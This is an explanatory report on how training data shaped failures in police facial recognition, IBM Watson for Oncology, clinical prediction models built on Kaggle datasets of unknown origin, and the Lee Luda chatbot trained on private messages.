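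The inspectors called for clearer legislation, because no comprehensive law governs the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office had published *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response to a public consultation.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers, filler images and number of searches as the Cognitec test. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest score for a stranger was 3,051, so at any threshold between the two, the algorithm returned every true match and no false ones for every group. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's, so the thresholds are not comparable.

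Outside that range, some results differed between groups. At a lower threshold of 2,010, the false positive identification rate was 3.5% for White, 6.3% for Asian and 6.6% for Black subjects, though these differences were not statistically significant. At a higher threshold of 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of White and 92.5% of Black subjects who were in the database. The Asian rate was significantly higher than the other two.

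The result is a large improvement, but the same limits apply as in the first test. A database of 19 million photographs will contain closer lookalikes, and poor camera footage may lower the scores of true matches. The scores of lookalikes and true matches could then overlap, and police would again have to choose between missing suspects and flagging the wrong people. Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that a chief constable sets one for all forces, so the arrangement that produced the 2024 reversal was still in place.

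In the same answer, Jones said that police would test the new service "in the coming months" and that the results would inform decisions about its rollout. It is unclear whether the service has since gone live. In November, the inspectors found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often than others, which suggests that police were using the old algorithm at least during the inspection.

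The algorithm may eventually also be used for identity checks on the street. Wilding and Dathan (2026) report in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* that forces are adopting phone apps for these checks. A false match in a street check would affect the person in front of the officer, whereas in a retrospective search it affects someone whose photograph is on file.

### Whether training data caused the disparities

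Unrepresentative training data is a common explanation for such disparities. Software trained on few images of Black women may be worse at distinguishing between them, and so give high similarity scores to images of different women. The National Physical Laboratory's results are consistent with this explanation, but the laboratory did not test it, because it measured the finished products and did not inspect the data Cognitec or Idemia had used to train them.

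Much of the early evidence came from Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong in up to 34.7% of cases, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding a person in a database, and the shortage of dark-skinned women in common test collections is not direct evidence about the companies' own training data.

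In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. When comparing two pictures to decide whether they showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and Black faces as for White ones. Some algorithms from Asian countries had no such gap between Asian and White faces. Developers there may have trained on more Asian faces, which would support the view that training data causes the gap. However, an algorithm's country of origin is only a rough guide to its training data, and NIST did not examine the cause.

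The two British tests used the same people and photographs. At a setting where Cognitec's overall false positive identification rate was 2.7%, the rate was 0.04% for White subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At a setting where Idemia's overall rate was 2.0%, the rates were 1.5% and 2.4%. Because Idemia's gap was much smaller on the same pictures, the volunteers' faces and the picture quality cannot by themselves explain Cognitec's large gap. The cause must lie partly in how the companies built their products, including the design of the model and the way it processes images as well as the training data.

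Current rankings do not settle the question either, because a high place for overall accuracy does not show how errors are distributed between groups or what the developer trained on. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, reports that a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, has risen sharply in NIST's table for searches of one face against many. To isolate the effect of the data, a developer would have to train the same model on two sets of photographs that differed only in whom they showed, and run identical searches with both versions.

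## IBM Watson for Oncology and its invented patients

IBM trained Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, largely on patients whom doctors had made up, whereas the systems in the earlier cases used records of real people. The program shared its name with the computer that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. David Ferrucci, who led that computer's development, warned colleagues that it recognised word patterns and predicted answers to questions, and was not ready for general commercial use. Ferrucci said his warning "wasn't the marketing message", according to Advisory Board (2021), which summarises reporting by Steve Lohr.

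IBM chose cancer for its first venture into health care. In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, agreed that the hospital's specialists would train Watson for Oncology. In a separate project, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston used Watson technology to build its own advisory system, and had great difficulty getting it to read patients' records.

### How Watson ranked treatments

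A hospital entered a patient's details, such as the type and stage of the tumour and any earlier treatment. The software then listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), along with relevant medical articles. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the ranking came from training by a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, not from the articles.

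Reporters watched three of the hospital's specialists and five IBM engineers prepare the software for bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what the software should recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy, although there was little evidence for any of the options. Marisa Kollmeier, a radiation oncologist, called this "the hard part of this whole game".

The label was therefore the treatment these specialists preferred, used as a proxy for the treatment most likely to help. The training did not use patients' outcomes, so the software could not learn that a favoured treatment had worked badly. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the hospital's "very unapologetic bias", arguing that long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials.

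### A few hundred cases per cancer

Doctors devised the "synthetic" cases used to train Watson for Oncology, according to internal IBM presentations from June and July 2017 described in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). One or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer. Across eight cancers, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers "without statistical input".

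These are small numbers for the decisions involved. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, nearly ten times the number of ovarian cases. A model can generalise from similar cases, so it does not need an example of every combination, but it has few similar cases to use for unusual patients. With only one or two trainers, the model could also learn a doctor's personal habits without colleagues' choices to balance them.

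Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the developers had started with historical cases in 2014, but that IBM found invented ones more suitable. Old records reflect old standards of care, while doctors can write new cases when the standards change and include treatments their hospital seldom gives. These arguments are reasonable, but Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor, told STAT that he would want evidence that the invented cases resembled real ones. The hospital said it had designed them to represent its own patients, which would not make them representative of patients elsewhere.

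If the same doctors had chosen treatments for 10,000 real patients, the labels would still have reflected their preferences, and the model would have learned those preferences more precisely. Andrew Norden, the IBM deputy health chief who gave the presentations, suggested either adding more cases that reflected the hospital's practice or basing the recommendations on standard guidelines and adapting them to each location. Only the second option would have made the software less dependent on one hospital.

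Customers had little chance of judging this, because IBM described the data differently in public. John Kelly, a senior vice president, said in 2018 that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data". A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that using it was like a "worldwide consultation". IBM knew where these cases came from, whereas some medical models use datasets whose origin nobody can establish.

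### Doctors' notes at MD Anderson

MD Anderson's system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to take facts directly from medical records, but much of a cancer patient's history is in free text. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said in the STAT article republished by Scientific American that getting a machine to read a record had proved "a lot harder than anyone thought". Her team spent many hours dealing with acronyms, shorthand, human errors and differences in writing style.

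Even short clinical notes can be hard for software to interpret. "R/o mets" usually means a doctor wants to rule out metastases (spread of the cancer), while "mets ruled out" means tests found none. A program that looks for the word "mets" could wrongly record in both cases that the cancer has spread. Small error rates also add up. If a recommendation needs 15 facts and the software reads each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all 15 right for only about 46% of patients (0.95¹⁵).

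University of Texas auditors later examined the project. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) puts the spending at $62.1 million. About $39 million went to IBM and $23 million to the consulting firm PwC, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016, and the system was not in clinical use that month.

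The text problem explains only part of the failure. Engadget (2017) reports that the project switched its focus from leukaemia to lung cancer, and that the hospital then changed its records software, which Watson could not work with without an overhaul. Payments did not depend on meeting tangible goals. The auditors also found violations of procurement rules under Chin's leadership, so she had some reason to stress the technical obstacles. However, Dark Daily quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that researchers also found Watson could not mine patients' records as they had expected.

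Watson for Oncology relied less on reading notes because staff could type in the details. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering them. IBM said the product could extract a substantial amount of text from records, but a clinician had to verify the results.

### Agreement with doctors in other countries

IBM promoted the product with studies of "concordance", the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched the doctors' choice. IBM announced on its blog that Watson "agrees" with expert doctors in the vast majority of cases. It cited results from Manipal, an Indian hospital group, where the rate was 96% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer.

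The results varied much more widely across all the published research. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology from five countries. The table gives some of the results.

| Country | Cancer | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% |
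| China | Breast | 1,977 | 56% |
| South Korea | Breast | 95 | 23.2% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 65.8% |
| China | Ovarian | 24 | 95.8% |
| China | Stomach | 42 | 11.9% |

The studies did not all count agreement the same way. The Indian study counted a doctor's choice as agreement if Watson either recommended it (62% of choices) or listed it "for consideration" (another 31%). Counting only the recommended treatments would have lowered the reported rate from 93% to 62%.

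Some disagreements with Watson stemmed mainly from local drug availability and insurance coverage rather than medical judgement. In one Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, agreement was only 27.5%, and 40.5% of the mismatches arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs not yet available in China. After insurance in South Korea began to cover newer biological drugs for colorectal cancer, Watson continued to put older chemotherapy first, and agreement in metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

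Other disagreements raise doubts about Watson's training. In the Chinese study of 1,977 patients, doctors attributed a third of the mismatches (about one in seven of all patients) to Watson's departures from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines, a standard American reference. This supports the complaint in IBM's internal documents that the New York hospital's advice sometimes deviated from these guidelines.

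Even advice that is sound in New York may not suit another country. Doctors in Taiwan often gave lower doses to limit side effects, and a hospital in Bangkok followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and dropped the project, saying Watson put too much weight on American studies. The test covered only 31 cases, and the low agreement rate does not show whether Watson or the oncologists were right.

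IBM said hospitals could adapt the system to local treatments and costs. Nan Chen, who managed it in Bangkok, found that doctors saw little point in having Watson repeat what they had just taught it.

### Why agreement does not measure benefit

If Watson always recommended what the doctors had already chosen, it would not improve anyone's treatment. Its effect through the choice of treatment is:

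average benefit = share of patients whose treatment changes × average improvement among them

A 93% agreement rate with doctors doesn't show whether Watson helps or harms patients overall. Suppose Watson agrees with the doctors on 930 of 1,000 patients, and the doctors follow its advice for the other 70. The product may be worth having if the change helps 50 of those patients and harms 20, but it is dangerous if it helps 20 and harms 50.

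Watson could still save doctors time if it usually agreed with them. S.P. Somashekhar, a surgeon at Manipal, said that for every case his panel of 20 doctors discussed, there were five others it could not discuss. But a hospital using Watson for those other cases would need to know that the panel's choices were good and that Watson would match the choices the panel would have made.

Norden told Fierce Biotech that a 90% agreement rate in India validated the system as useful (*IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options*). But in his June 2017 presentation, he described the agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company.

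Some Chinese studies compared the survival of patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice with that of other patients. In one study of stomach cancer, the first group lived for an average of 30.0 months and the second for 16.4 months. Watson did not necessarily cause the difference, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail or the disease is advanced. Wu and colleagues raise this concern about a similar result in colorectal cancer, where patients with advanced disease had both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival.

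*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports a more informative, blinded comparison. It paired Watson's advice with the treatment that patients at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had received. Where the two differed, oncologists from the hospital judged both options without knowing which was Watson's. Of 313 pairs, they rejected Watson's option in 75 (24%) and the original doctor's in 47 (15%). Both counts include 28 pairs in which they rejected both options. For lung cancer, they rejected only Watson's option in 19 pairs and only the doctor's in four.

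IBM funded the study, which included only cases where Watson's recommended treatments were available in Thailand, and this probably favoured the product. But the panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that followed the hospital's own practice, which favoured the doctors. In the 32 pairs where the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one, it preferred Watson's in 18. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite another study in which Watson's advice changed 5% of decisions about complex breast cancers, and adherence to guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. That is evidence of an effect on doctors' decisions, but not on patients' health.

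### Unsafe advice and the evidence of harm

IBM's documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to such patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the example came from system testing and did not involve a real patient.

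The Bangkok panel separately rejected Watson's recommendation of bevacizumab for a patient with advanced lung cancer, partly because of the bleeding risk. The patient's doctor had already chosen a different treatment without seeing the recommendation.

Fortune (2018) wrote that "no patients were harmed", but STAT had reported only that the documents did not mention any harm. The Japan Times (2018) wrote more carefully that there were no reports of injured patients, and nobody appears to have publicly identified one since. The lack of reports does not establish that the product was safe, because cancer patients often get worse even on good treatment, so a doctor might not connect a death to a bad recommendation.

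IBM said STAT's account was neither accurate nor timely, and that the company had released 11 software updates in the previous year. According to Healthcare Dive, IBM also said the product had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. That total does not show how many patients received a different treatment because of Watson.

The risk depended on who was using Watson. In an American study of breast cancer cited by Wu and colleagues, specialists agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time, with or without its help. Among doctors new to the field, agreement rose from 62.5% to 87.9% when they used it. At a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. Doctors at such hospitals had the most to gain from expert advice but were also the least likely to notice a mistake.

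The documented losses were mainly money and staff time. Besides MD Anderson's $62.1 million, hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products, sometimes plus consulting costs. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

### How the product ended

By 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or reduced their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that IBM was considering selling the Watson Health division, which had nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit. In 2022 IBM sold the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. It is unclear exactly when IBM stopped selling Watson for Oncology, or whether it ever retrained the product in either of the ways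 Norden had proposed.

### Language models and cancer records

GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could extract facts from cancer doctors' notes without special training for the task. It still left out some information and invented some details, so its errors differed from those of a program that could not interpret an abbreviation.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed 15 studies that asked language models for treatment advice. Agreement with hospital panels ranged from 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 on ten breast-cancer cases to 93% for ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 171 prostate-cancer cases. In a separate study of 138 soft-tissue cancers, ChatGPT-4o gave relevant and personalised advice but sometimes made up information or put treatments in the wrong order.

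The review's search ended in February 2025, and newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the results are a poor guide to what language models can do with a patient's notes in late 2026. Most of the studies, like the Watson studies, measured agreement with doctors, so they could not show whether patients would do better.

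## Stroke and diabetes models built on data of unknown origin

A clinical prediction model estimates a person's chance of having or developing a disease from facts such as age, weight and blood sugar. Building one requires patient records, which are slow and costly to collect, so many researchers download a ready-made dataset. A popular source is Kaggle, a Google-owned website where people share data and compete to build the most accurate models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that Kaggle has over 550,000 datasets and 28 million users.

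Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, was searching for data when he noticed that many health datasets on Kaggle came with no information about their origin. He and three colleagues chose two popular ones, on stroke and diabetes, and identified 125 published studies that had built prediction models on them (a February preprint had counted 124). They reported the results in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026). They found evidence of clinical use for three of the models, a medical-device patent that cited one, and 86 review articles that cited the models.

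IBM at least knew that doctors had made up Watson's cases. Nobody has established whether the people in these two datasets exist.

### The missing provenance

The researchers assessed both datasets using TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what a report on a prediction model should contain. Collins, Moons and colleagues published it in *TRIPOD+AI statement* as an update to guidance from 2015, and Gary Collins also worked on the Kaggle study. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9 on the items about where data come from, according to a statement by Gibson's university, QUT (2026). Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the records were collected.

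A genuine but poorly documented dataset would also fail this test, because the checklist assesses reporting, not whether the data are real. But the standard is not hard to meet. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review that applied the same checklist to 36 studies, found that nearly all reported their data sources, dates and settings.

A copy of the description that accompanies the *Stroke Prediction Dataset* lists 12 columns, including age, marital status, average blood glucose and whether the patient had a stroke. Under acknowledgements, the person who uploaded the data left the warning "(Confidential Source) - Use only for educational purposes".

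Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes how some researchers gave conflicting origins for the stroke data: clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, health records from the consulting firm McKinsey, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who supervised Gibson's work, said that most of these researchers were "clearly lying", though some may have repeated a claim they had read elsewhere.

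### Signs in the data

The records themselves should have raised doubts. The datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Hospital records usually have gaps because patients miss appointments and doctors do not order every test for everyone. In a widely circulated version of the stroke file, only 201 of 61,320 cells (0.3%) are blank.

The count of blank cells leaves out smoking histories entered as "Unknown", which are also missing information. A search for identical rows finds none in this version of the stroke file, but every row has its own identification number, so the search would miss a patient entered twice under different numbers.

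There could also be innocent explanations. Two real people can match on a few coarse facts, and somebody may have removed incomplete records before uploading the file. Documents on the data's origin would settle such questions, but there are none. Gibson and colleagues therefore concluded only that they could not verify either dataset's authenticity, not that someone had fabricated the records. That is still enough reason not to base patients' treatment on the data.

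### Why duplicates inflate accuracy

Duplicate records can make a test unreliable even if every original record is genuine. When developers split the records at random, one copy of a patient's record may land in the training set and another in the test set, so the model is tested on a record it was trained on.

Suppose that a model gives the recorded answer for every patient it has seen in training. Its measured accuracy is then:

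measured accuracy = d + (1 − d) × a

Here d is the share of test records with a copy in the training set, and a is the model's accuracy on new patients.

If 1,000 patients appear twice in a file of 10,000 records, and a developer trains on a random 80% of the records and tests on the other 2,000, about 400 of the test records will belong to duplicated patients. About 320 of those will have their other copy in the training set, so d is 16%. If the model correctly classifies 70% of new patients and every patient it was trained on, it gets 320 + 0.7 × 1,680 = 1,496 test records right, and the developer reports an accuracy of 74.8%. More copies make the problem worse, because when a patient appears three times, the chance that a test record has a copy in the training set rises from 80% to 96%.

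Duplicate records can make a model appear to have learned something even if there was nothing to learn. If the labels were coin flips, its accuracy on new patients would be 50%, but the same test would give 58%. A flexible model that memorises individual records gains more from duplicates than a simple one that does not, so a developer comparing several models may choose the one that memorised most.

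Deleting the duplicates before dividing the data removes this inflation. But if someone generated the records from a simple rule, a model could still score well by learning that rule. Testing on real patients would expose this. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that one successful external validation is not enough, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time.

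High accuracy may be a sign of bad data. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers published since 2023 that reported predicting blood groups from fingerprints with high accuracy. Their images came from several Kaggle collections, which appear to derive from a single original dataset that contained no blood types. If someone had added the blood types at random, a sound test would have shown accuracy no better than chance. The high scores could be due to copies of the same images in both the training and test sets, labels that followed some visible feature of the images, or invented results.

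### Credibility through citation

Gibson and Barnett posted their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of one of the papers, replied with a list of 25 other articles that used the same dataset. He argued that the dataset's presence in the literature showed "it remains a commonly accepted resource".

Twenty-five papers that share a dataset provide no more evidence of its origin than one paper does, and if the records are false, all 25 are wrong. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney-disease models, notes which studies share data so that repeated tests on one dataset do not count as independent confirmation.

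The 86 review articles compounded the problem through what Barnett called a "laundering effect", in which few readers go back to the data once a model appears in a review. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that researchers defended their use of the stroke data in a July 2026 preprint by noting that more than 100 articles had used it. They took that figure from the work in which Barnett and his colleagues had warned against the dataset.

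The description of the stroke data has also moved to other repositories, including Mendeley Data, where it appeared in January 2026 under the more medical title *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026). Uddin (2025), in *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 50,000 records modelled on the Kaggle original and labelled them synthetic, so users of that version at least know that the records do not describe real patients.

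Barnett and Gibson attribute the spread of such models partly to pressure to publish and partly to Kaggle's rewards, neither of which depends on whether the data are real. People who upload popular datasets to Kaggle earn rankings and badges that they can put on a CV.

### Celebrities in a stroke dataset

After the February preprint, Gibson searched Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke" and soon found a paper in *Scientific Reports* on detecting strokes from pictures of faces. The paper's training data included a Kaggle dataset of 1,024 images, supposedly of different patients. The dataset contained several pictures of George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, and one of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a hostile blog post on such research, quotes the uploader as saying he collected the pictures from Google Images for an experiment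 in generating images.

Many of the other pictures showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke. Doctors need to distinguish the two quickly because a stroke is an emergency. A model trained on these pictures would learn to classify both as strokes.

Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was "scientific nonsense", but the site's rules did not prohibit scientifically worthless data, and his complaint failed. He then matched four of the photographs, several of which appeared to show a girl under 18, to an old article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. He alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle about copyright. Copying the photographs did breach the site's rules, and by late July 2026 Kaggle had removed the dataset.

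### Children's faces labelled as autistic

Missing consent was a more serious problem in a dataset of children's faces. Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, compiled it in 2019 from more than 2,900 photographs on websites about autism and elsewhere on the internet, half labelled autistic and half not. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* found at least 90 publications that cited a version of the dataset.

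Dorothy Bishop, a neuropsychologist at the University of Oxford, pointed out that nobody could confirm a diagnosis without identifying the child. Doctors diagnose autism by assessing behaviour, not faces. The photographs also varied in angle, lighting and expression, which would hide any small difference between the groups. The two groups' photographs came from different places on the internet, so a model could have scored well by using differences between the websites' pictures to sort the children.

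The children and their families probably did not agree to this use. Piosenka replied to a critic on Kaggle that the pictures were public and that nothing could be more ethical than helping with early detection of autism. But Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, told The Transmitter that putting a picture online is not consent to its use in research. Accurate diagnoses would have made the dataset more useful, but families could still have objected to the use of the pictures.

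Kaggle removed the original dataset by May 2022 for violating its terms of service. Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted what appeared to be copies on Kaggle. These copies disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Google in late 2025.

### The same faults in COVID-19 models

Medical researchers had seen such failures on a larger scale during the pandemic. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* counts over 1,000 papers on using deep learning to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed 232 algorithms for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and judged none fit for clinical use (MIT Technology Review, 2021). White (2023) cites a later review in which only 7 of 606 models were potentially useful.

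Derek Driggs and colleagues at the University of Cambridge examined models that read medical images. According to IEEE Spectrum, only 62 of 415 studies passed two quality checks, and none of those 62 produced a model fit for use, although clinics were already using two of the models. In 16 of the 62 studies, the healthy examples were scans of children's lungs while the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could do well by telling children from adults. Other teams did not specify where their data came from.

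Ben Van Calster, who worked on the COVID-19 reviews and on TRIPOD+AI, told Retraction Watch that Gibson's findings did not surprise him. The pandemic gave researchers a reason to hurry, but the stroke and diabetes papers kept appearing long after the reviews had described the problem.

### Replies and retractions

Kaggle said that it relies on users to describe their own data and that the stroke and diabetes datasets did not violate its terms. It called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" for developing and comparing models, though not as primary evidence for medical decisions. That distinction is sensible, but users can apply it only if the data are labelled as synthetic, and these were not. When Gibson reported the misuse, a representative said that Kaggle was working on ways to highlight synthetic data and that it was "unclear what response you are looking for". The researchers wanted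 both datasets removed, but the stroke data were still online in late July 2026.

The publishers acted more slowly on the stroke and diabetes papers than on those using children's faces. Springer Nature had published 11 of the 124 papers in the preprint's count, MDPI 11 and Elsevier nine. All three said they were investigating or would do so, but together they had published only a quarter of the papers, so even prompt action by all three would have left most of the papers to other publishers. Springer Nature's journal *Scientific Reports* had retracted three papers by May, including Ramzan's in April, because the researchers could not provide information about the data's origin or accuracy. By 10 July QUT had counted seven retractions, about 6% of the 125 papers. Barnett and Gibson had asked for an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, on every paper in their count.

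*Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on stroke faces on 29 June and removed its text to protect the people pictured. The paper's corresponding author had not responded to Retraction Watch when it published its report in May. Other researchers had already used the pictures in at least two papers published in 2026.

Springer Nature searched its catalogue for publications using the autism dataset and decided to retract 38 papers, conference papers and book chapters, removing the contents of all but one. It had nearly finished by March 2026, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The engineering society IEEE put expressions of concern on 25 articles, and Elsevier, PLOS and Wiley retracted others, but dozens of papers still had no notice. One team whose paper received an expression of concern in the journal *Heliyon* told the editors that it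 had not known about the problems.

Retraction warns readers about a paper, but it does not disable a calculator, correct the reviews that cite the paper or stop people downloading the data again. Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require provenance before publication. Dominy's *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* reports a stricter proposal from Felix Ritchie, a data-governance researcher, for a register of validated datasets that journals would require. Ritchie's colleague Elizabeth Green doubts that restricting access to data is the answer, because open collections can help doctors recognise rare conditions.

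Some researchers have begun to disclose the problem themselves. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, a 2026 study, states that its 1,000 records cannot be confirmed to come from real patients, and uses them only as a benchmark for methods. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound for Seven-Category Retinopathy Fundus* reports results from both its original pooled eye images, which failed a provenance audit, and the dataset rebuilt in response. Nobody yet knows how common the fault is, and Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out.

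### Clinical use and unmeasured harm

Gibson and colleagues documented clinical use of three models, but nobody has documented harm to a patient. The evidence of use is also thin. Retraction Watch describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third that said its model was being deployed in a local heart clinic. These are the developers' own statements, and two concern plans or work in progress. The patent, owned by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, cites a model, but that does not show that a device on sale contains it.

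Developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools. The Medical Republic reported in July 2026 that two of these, both stroke-risk calculators, were still open to the public, and it is unclear whether they still are. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles, but no policy document cited any of the studies.

Someone could go without treatment because of a falsely low score, or receive treatment they do not need because of a falsely high one. To find out whether either has happened, investigators would need a log of each person's details, score, date and model version. They would also need to know what the doctor or user did next and what that person would probably have done without the score, which they could estimate, for example, from decisions that doctors recorded before seeing it. They could then use hospital and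 death records to find out who later had a stroke or developed diabetes.

A stroke after a low score would not prove that the model was faulty. Among 1,000 people who each have a 2% risk, about 20 will have a stroke even if the model is exactly right. Investigators would have to compare the number of strokes at each score with the number the model predicted, and trace the cases in which a wrong score changed someone's care. A clinic might have the records to do this, but if the model ran on a public website that does not ask for names, investigators could not connect a score to what later happened to the person.

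## Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot trained on private messages

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, built the chatbot Lee Luda from private conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messaging app. Nobody doubted that the people in this data were real, as they had with the stroke and diabetes records. The messages suited a chatbot meant to write like a young Korean, but their writers had not properly agreed to this use.

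Scatter Lab launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Its persona was a 20-year-old student called Lee Luda, often spelled Iruda in English accounts. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* that it had over 320,000 users by early January, 85% of them teenagers. *South Korea*, a summary by the data-protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives a figure of more than 750,000 users within a month of the launch.

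### From dating advice to a chatbot

Scatter Lab already ran two relationship apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love gave the company their KakaoTalk conversations, which it analysed to offer dating advice. South Korea's data-protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab used conversations from both apps to develop and run Lee Luda between February 2020 and January 2021.

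The company trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. Every conversation also contained messages from someone else, so the data probably included the words of many more than 600,000 people, some of whom might never have opened either app. It is unclear whether the regulator considered these other people's consent separately.

The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the uses of the data. According to Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to the policy. Unlike people whose photographs are scraped from the web for datasets, users had sent the company their messages themselves, but they had done so to get relationship advice.

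### How private details reached strangers

Lee Luda answered each user by picking a message from a response database rather than composing a reply. Scatter Lab filled this database with about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, which served as reference data. It used the 9.4 billion messages as training data.

Chatbots of this kind usually score each stored message for how well it would continue the conversation:

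reply = the message r in the database with the highest score s(c, r)

Here c is the conversation so far, and s is a scoring rule the model learned from its training data. Suppose a woman once texted her boyfriend "Send it to this account", followed by the number. If a stranger asked Lee Luda where to send money, the woman's message might score highest, and the stranger would receive the account number exactly as she typed it. Deleting the message from the database would stop this leak, even if the model had also trained on it.

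Scatter Lab told users that it had de-identified all its training data. The regulator found that the company had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used to train its algorithms.

Even a more careful company would have struggled to clean this material. Park, a partner at a Korean law firm, notes that finding and removing every personal detail in unstructured data is very hard. A small sample that Scatter Lab posted on the code-sharing site GitHub contained 22 first names in 1,431 messages. At that rate, 100 million messages would contain about 1.5 million names, and a filter that caught 99% of them would miss about 15,000. The sample may not have been typical of the whole database.

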